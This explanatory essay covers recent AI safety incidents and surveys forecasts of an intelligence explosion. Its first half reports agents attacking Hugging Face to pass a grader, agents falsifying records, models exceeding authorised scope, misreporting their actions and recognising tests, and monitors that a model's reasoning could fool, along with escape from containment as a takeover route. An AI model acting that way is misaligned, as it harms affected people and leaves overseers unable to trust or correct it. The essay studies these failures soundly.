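OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it. The company had planned to release the model in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

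Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, one tests whether a model stays within the scope people have authorised, and the other tests how it reports what it has done. Doing worse on both is more serious than doing worse on either alone, because people rely partly on a model's reports to find out when it has gone beyond what they authorised.

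The early warning worked here, since tests exposed a fault and OpenAI scrapped the model. But the decision came only eleven weeks after agents at the company had attacked Hugging Face, and the new model was worse than the old one at staying within its task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

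### Hidden aims or too much persistence

Most of the evidence suggests that these systems pursued their assigned tasks too hard. The Hugging Face agents wrote mainly about how to get a passing score. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it studied had falsified small parts of those records. Where agents explained why they wanted to alter records, their aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the exercise. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised it, as one would expect if the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

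The case for hidden aims begins with doubts about the reasons models give. Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Measurements of its internal activity are weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed.

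Overeagerness does not easily explain the agents that gave up their own chance of passing, because they were no longer pursuing their own exercises. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers", which nobody had asked them to do. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other cases where models act on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

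Excessive pursuit of tasks is still the better explanation, since nothing in these accounts suggests a plan that extends beyond the test. But that explanation isn't very comforting, because a drive to get a passing score whatever the rules is an aim that nobody chose, which is the first step of the takeover argument. A much stronger system with this drive might find that the surest way to pass was to control the people and machines that do the grading. As with Bostrom's AI that wants to please its sponsor, there would be no earlier plot to discover.

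The two explanations imply different amounts of warning. An overeager system misbehaves whenever a rule gets in its way, so people should see failures at every level of ability. A system with lasting hidden aims may have reason to avoid misbehaving where people would notice. METR could not determine which kind of system the research model was, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

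### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes how the company tested the model, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour, because a model with hidden aims has a reason to behave well in any situation that looks like a test.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims. A model without hidden aims always passes the tests, and a model with them passes only 10% of the time if it can't tell that it is being tested. After a pass, the chance of hidden aims falls to about 1%. Now suppose a model with hidden aims has a 90% chance of recognising the tests, and always passes when it does. A pass then lowers the chance of hidden aims only to about 9%, so the developers have learned almost nothing.

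Bad behaviour in tests also becomes harder to interpret. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran two newer models in it, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both sometimes took harmful actions, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better if they had thought real people could be hurt, or they might have found an excuse, as Mythos 5 did.

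Tests can also miss a failure simply because they don't include the conditions in which it occurs. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave this badly, because they had never included a security exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The search of 481 million records found only seven runs as serious as these because such conditions were rare. When Anthropic recreated those conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

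### Whether the warnings are enough

These incidents count against the idea that the first serious failure will come without warning. Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of the same faults. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Worse cases followed in systems that people could still stop, study and replace. Shlegeris hoped for something close to this when he argued that developers could test remedies on systems too weak to take over.

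The remedies have had some effect. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in the harmful behaviours about 30% of the time, which is still high but well below the rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A fix that relies on models explaining themselves honestly may therefore fail in the most important cases.

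Chan and colleagues treat the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of AI systems getting around containment, and warn that more capable ones might keep operating outside their developers' computers. The July attack faded as many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face could still shut out the remaining agents. Neither the end of a run nor being shut out of Hugging Face would stop a system that had established itself on machines nobody was watching.

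The record of harmful behaviour also can't rule out that the most capable systems are waiting for a better chance. It includes only systems that acted and were caught, and the strongest models are inside the companies, where few outsiders can examine them. Nobody has reported a failed takeover attempt. That could mean that no system wants to take over, that none can plan an attempt yet, or that some expect better odds later. The lack of reported attempts is some evidence against there being systems that want to take over but expect to be replaced by models with different aims, since they would have less reason to wait. It is much weaker evidence against systems whose successors would share their aims.

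The Hugging Face agents' behaviour roughly fit the decision rule for waiting. The agents organising the group's experiments often recruited others that had almost used up their computing budgets and so had little to lose by taking a risk.

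## What researchers and forecasters expect

No AI system has been capable enough to take over, and no company has run its research without human researchers. People who forecast a rapid rise in capability therefore have to reason from weaker systems. Surveys show how many experts expect rapid progress, but those experts often mean different things by "rapid".

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round, which asked how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every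 desk-based occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 if it happens, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

This question only covers developments up to the point where an intelligence explosion would start. In the same round, experts were also asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 35% chance to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's and 11% to the top level, comparable to the rise of humans. Superintelligence would surely belong at the top level, however quickly it arrived, so to be consistent, these experts can't give an explosion by 2040 much more than an 11% chance.

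An earlier round came closer to asking about speed. It asked what percentage of panellists will say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" progress best describes what happened, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks and outcompeting any software engineer. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that this was not the question. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will, even though the first person expects most of the panel to reject the rapid scenario.

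METR (2025) and the same institute asked more precisely how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as far as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines extra hardware with better methods. The median estimate was 20% among 8 experts and 8% among 10 superforecasters. The last period that counts is 2027 and 2028. A period in which the pace rose steadily from two to four times the 2018–2024 rate would just qualify, because it would average three times that rate.

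METR also asked how the answers would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed. The two groups then nearly agreed about acceleration but still disagreed about its consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Only 18 people took part, so replacing one or two of them could have changed these medians a good deal.

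For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. They didn't ask how likely one was or how long it would take. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But 16 raised technical limits, such as compute or data, that made them doubt explosive growth. One researcher at a leading company thought self-improvement was already happening gradually, and objected to the idea that somebody would suddenly get it to work.

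Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Company researchers themselves mentioned that strong believers often leave universities to join the companies.

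The sample is weak evidence of the whole field's views. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and people who find the subject silly had little reason to take part. The answers are also out of date by the participants' own standards. Asked what would change their minds, they mentioned AI that could do 40-hour tasks, write 10,000 lines of correct code or make researchers ten times as productive. By late 2026, METR's time horizon had reached about 40 hours, agents had written a working 100,000-line compiler, and Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold boost in productivity.

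### The earlier surveys of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts ran much larger surveys of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Some respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In all three surveys, about half of them gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

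The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes AI that already does nearly all research, so respondents could agree with it without predicting an explosion. They were more cautious about AI advancing far beyond human level. In 2016, their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of human-level AI, and a 50% chance within thirty years.

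Wording had a large effect on the answers. In 2023, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median for every occupation was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Most of the people AI Impacts invited also didn't reply. These surveys show that the idea of an intelligence explosion was never confined to a fringe, but their exact percentages deserve little weight.

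### How well forecasters have done so far

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, Todd scored 18 months of predictions (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The expert panel had similar trouble. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that the best model at the end of the year would do 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a score of 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey ended.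 But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than it seemed.

People who follow AI closely have sometimes forecast its progress well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on company revenue. Those forecasters expected human-level AI around 2030, twenty years before the expert panel's median date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track the worldview behind *AI 2027*. The accuracy on benchmarks supports that worldview's account of current trends, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen after AI took over AI research.

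### MacAskill and Erdil

MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress, at today's pace, in one year. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are three and a half years apart. He gives a much larger software explosion a 10% to 20% chance, and says he could easily change his mind.

He also thinks how an explosion happens matters far more than when. He leans slightly towards thinking faster AI progress now would be good, partly because an explosion that began sooner would have less compute available and so be slower. A slower explosion only helps if people use the extra time during it better than they would have used the extra years before a later one.

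Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In the discussion it reports, held in November 2026 with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave a range of 10% to 20% over the next three years. The explosion Erdil described is a feedback loop on a fixed supply of compute that runs through many orders of magnitude and produces something like ten years of progress in six months. Unlike MacAskill's 10% to 20%, which assumes that AI has already automated the research, Erdil's estimate also accounts for the chance that this won't happen in time.

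Erdil, one of the better-known sceptics, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. He now expects AGI much sooner than he did in an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that it would take another three decades.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

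One reason was evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This spending shows how much researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research.

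The bigger reason was mathematics. Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want to understand concepts while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Patel thinks much of the available progress will come from persistence and from combining known ideas. He cites a friend at an AI company who believes researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

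The comparison is weaker for ideas that, unlike proofs, need large, expensive runs to test. AI researchers could generate such ideas far faster than a company could test them.

Patel, a podcaster, still objects that AI can't learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. Patel's forecast depends on AI first becoming good at AI research and then quickly overcoming its other weaknesses.

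### The AI 2027 authors

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In the scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

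Their dates have since moved a lot, in both directions. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved the forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any does.

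Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made the largest revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026). They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

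METR's report on Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues most. They estimate it implies that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in their scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The miss is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also to distrust the model behind it, and they couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. Their new dates also depend heavily on one company's results.

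### The forecasts side by side

Paul Christiano made the case for gradual takeoff in 2018, when he gave a sudden takeoff a one-in-three chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his current view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time between them | Chance |
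|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey | Any date from 2025 | Six years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace | Two years, ending before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| MacAskill | AI research fully automated | Three to five years of progress at today's pace | One year | Best guess; 10–20% for much more |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an explosion | About two years | Around 20% |
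| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same | About two years | Above 50% |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI matches the best experts in every field | Soon afterwards, by 2030 | Main expectation |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence | About a year | One scenario |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Just over a year | 35–65% |
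| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One year | One in three |

Erdil and Kokotajlo give different forecasts for the same event by the same date. Their main dispute is whether a software feedback loop can continue for long with a fixed supply of chips.

MacAskill and *AI 2027* may disagree less than it seems, because MacAskill forecasts how fast AI will progress, while *AI 2027* forecasts when it will reach a given level. Suppose that AI able to automate AI research is two years of ordinary progress short of beating experts in every field. At MacAskill's speed, closing that gap would take five to eight months. If the gap were ten years of ordinary progress, closing it would take two years or more. The two forecasts could therefore assume the same speed and still give very different dates, depending on how large they assume the gap will be.

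The speed of AI progress determines whether people would face a jump. If a company trains a new model every three months, MacAskill's best guess puts each model ahead of the last by 9 to 15 months of progress at today's pace. People could test models that far apart, though they would have to hurry. In Erdil's example, where ten years of progress happen in six months, each model would be five years ahead of the last, and most of the levels of capability in between might never exist as finished models.

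Yudkowsky and Soares aren't in the table because they don't forecast a speed. They think the path to superintelligence is hard to predict but the outcome is easy, like a chess game against Stockfish in which you can't foresee the moves but know that Stockfish will win. Disagreement among forecasters about dates is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

### What expert judgement adds

Nobody can check forecasts about automated AI research or takeover against thousands of past outcomes, as weather forecasters can with rain, so someone who has predicted benchmark scores well may still not understand what happens after AI reaches those scores. None of the surveys asked whether people would have time to test AI systems at intermediate levels of ability before superintelligence, which matters more for takeover than the date superintelligence arrives.

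The recent revisions also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent revisions would. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reconsidered their forecasts in response to the METR report.

Experts can still know things that aren't public. Company researchers see unreleased models and failed experiments, though they also have money and reputations at stake. Chan and colleagues include senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they warn a year of advances might take only weeks, but also call an explosion far from certain. The possibility is harder to dismiss when people building the systems take it seriously, but their agreement doesn't show how likely it is.

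Experts can also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, should learn a good deal from whether progress keeps accelerating at companies whose chip supply has stopped growing quickly. That evidence may come late, because companies are still adding chips as fast as they can get them.
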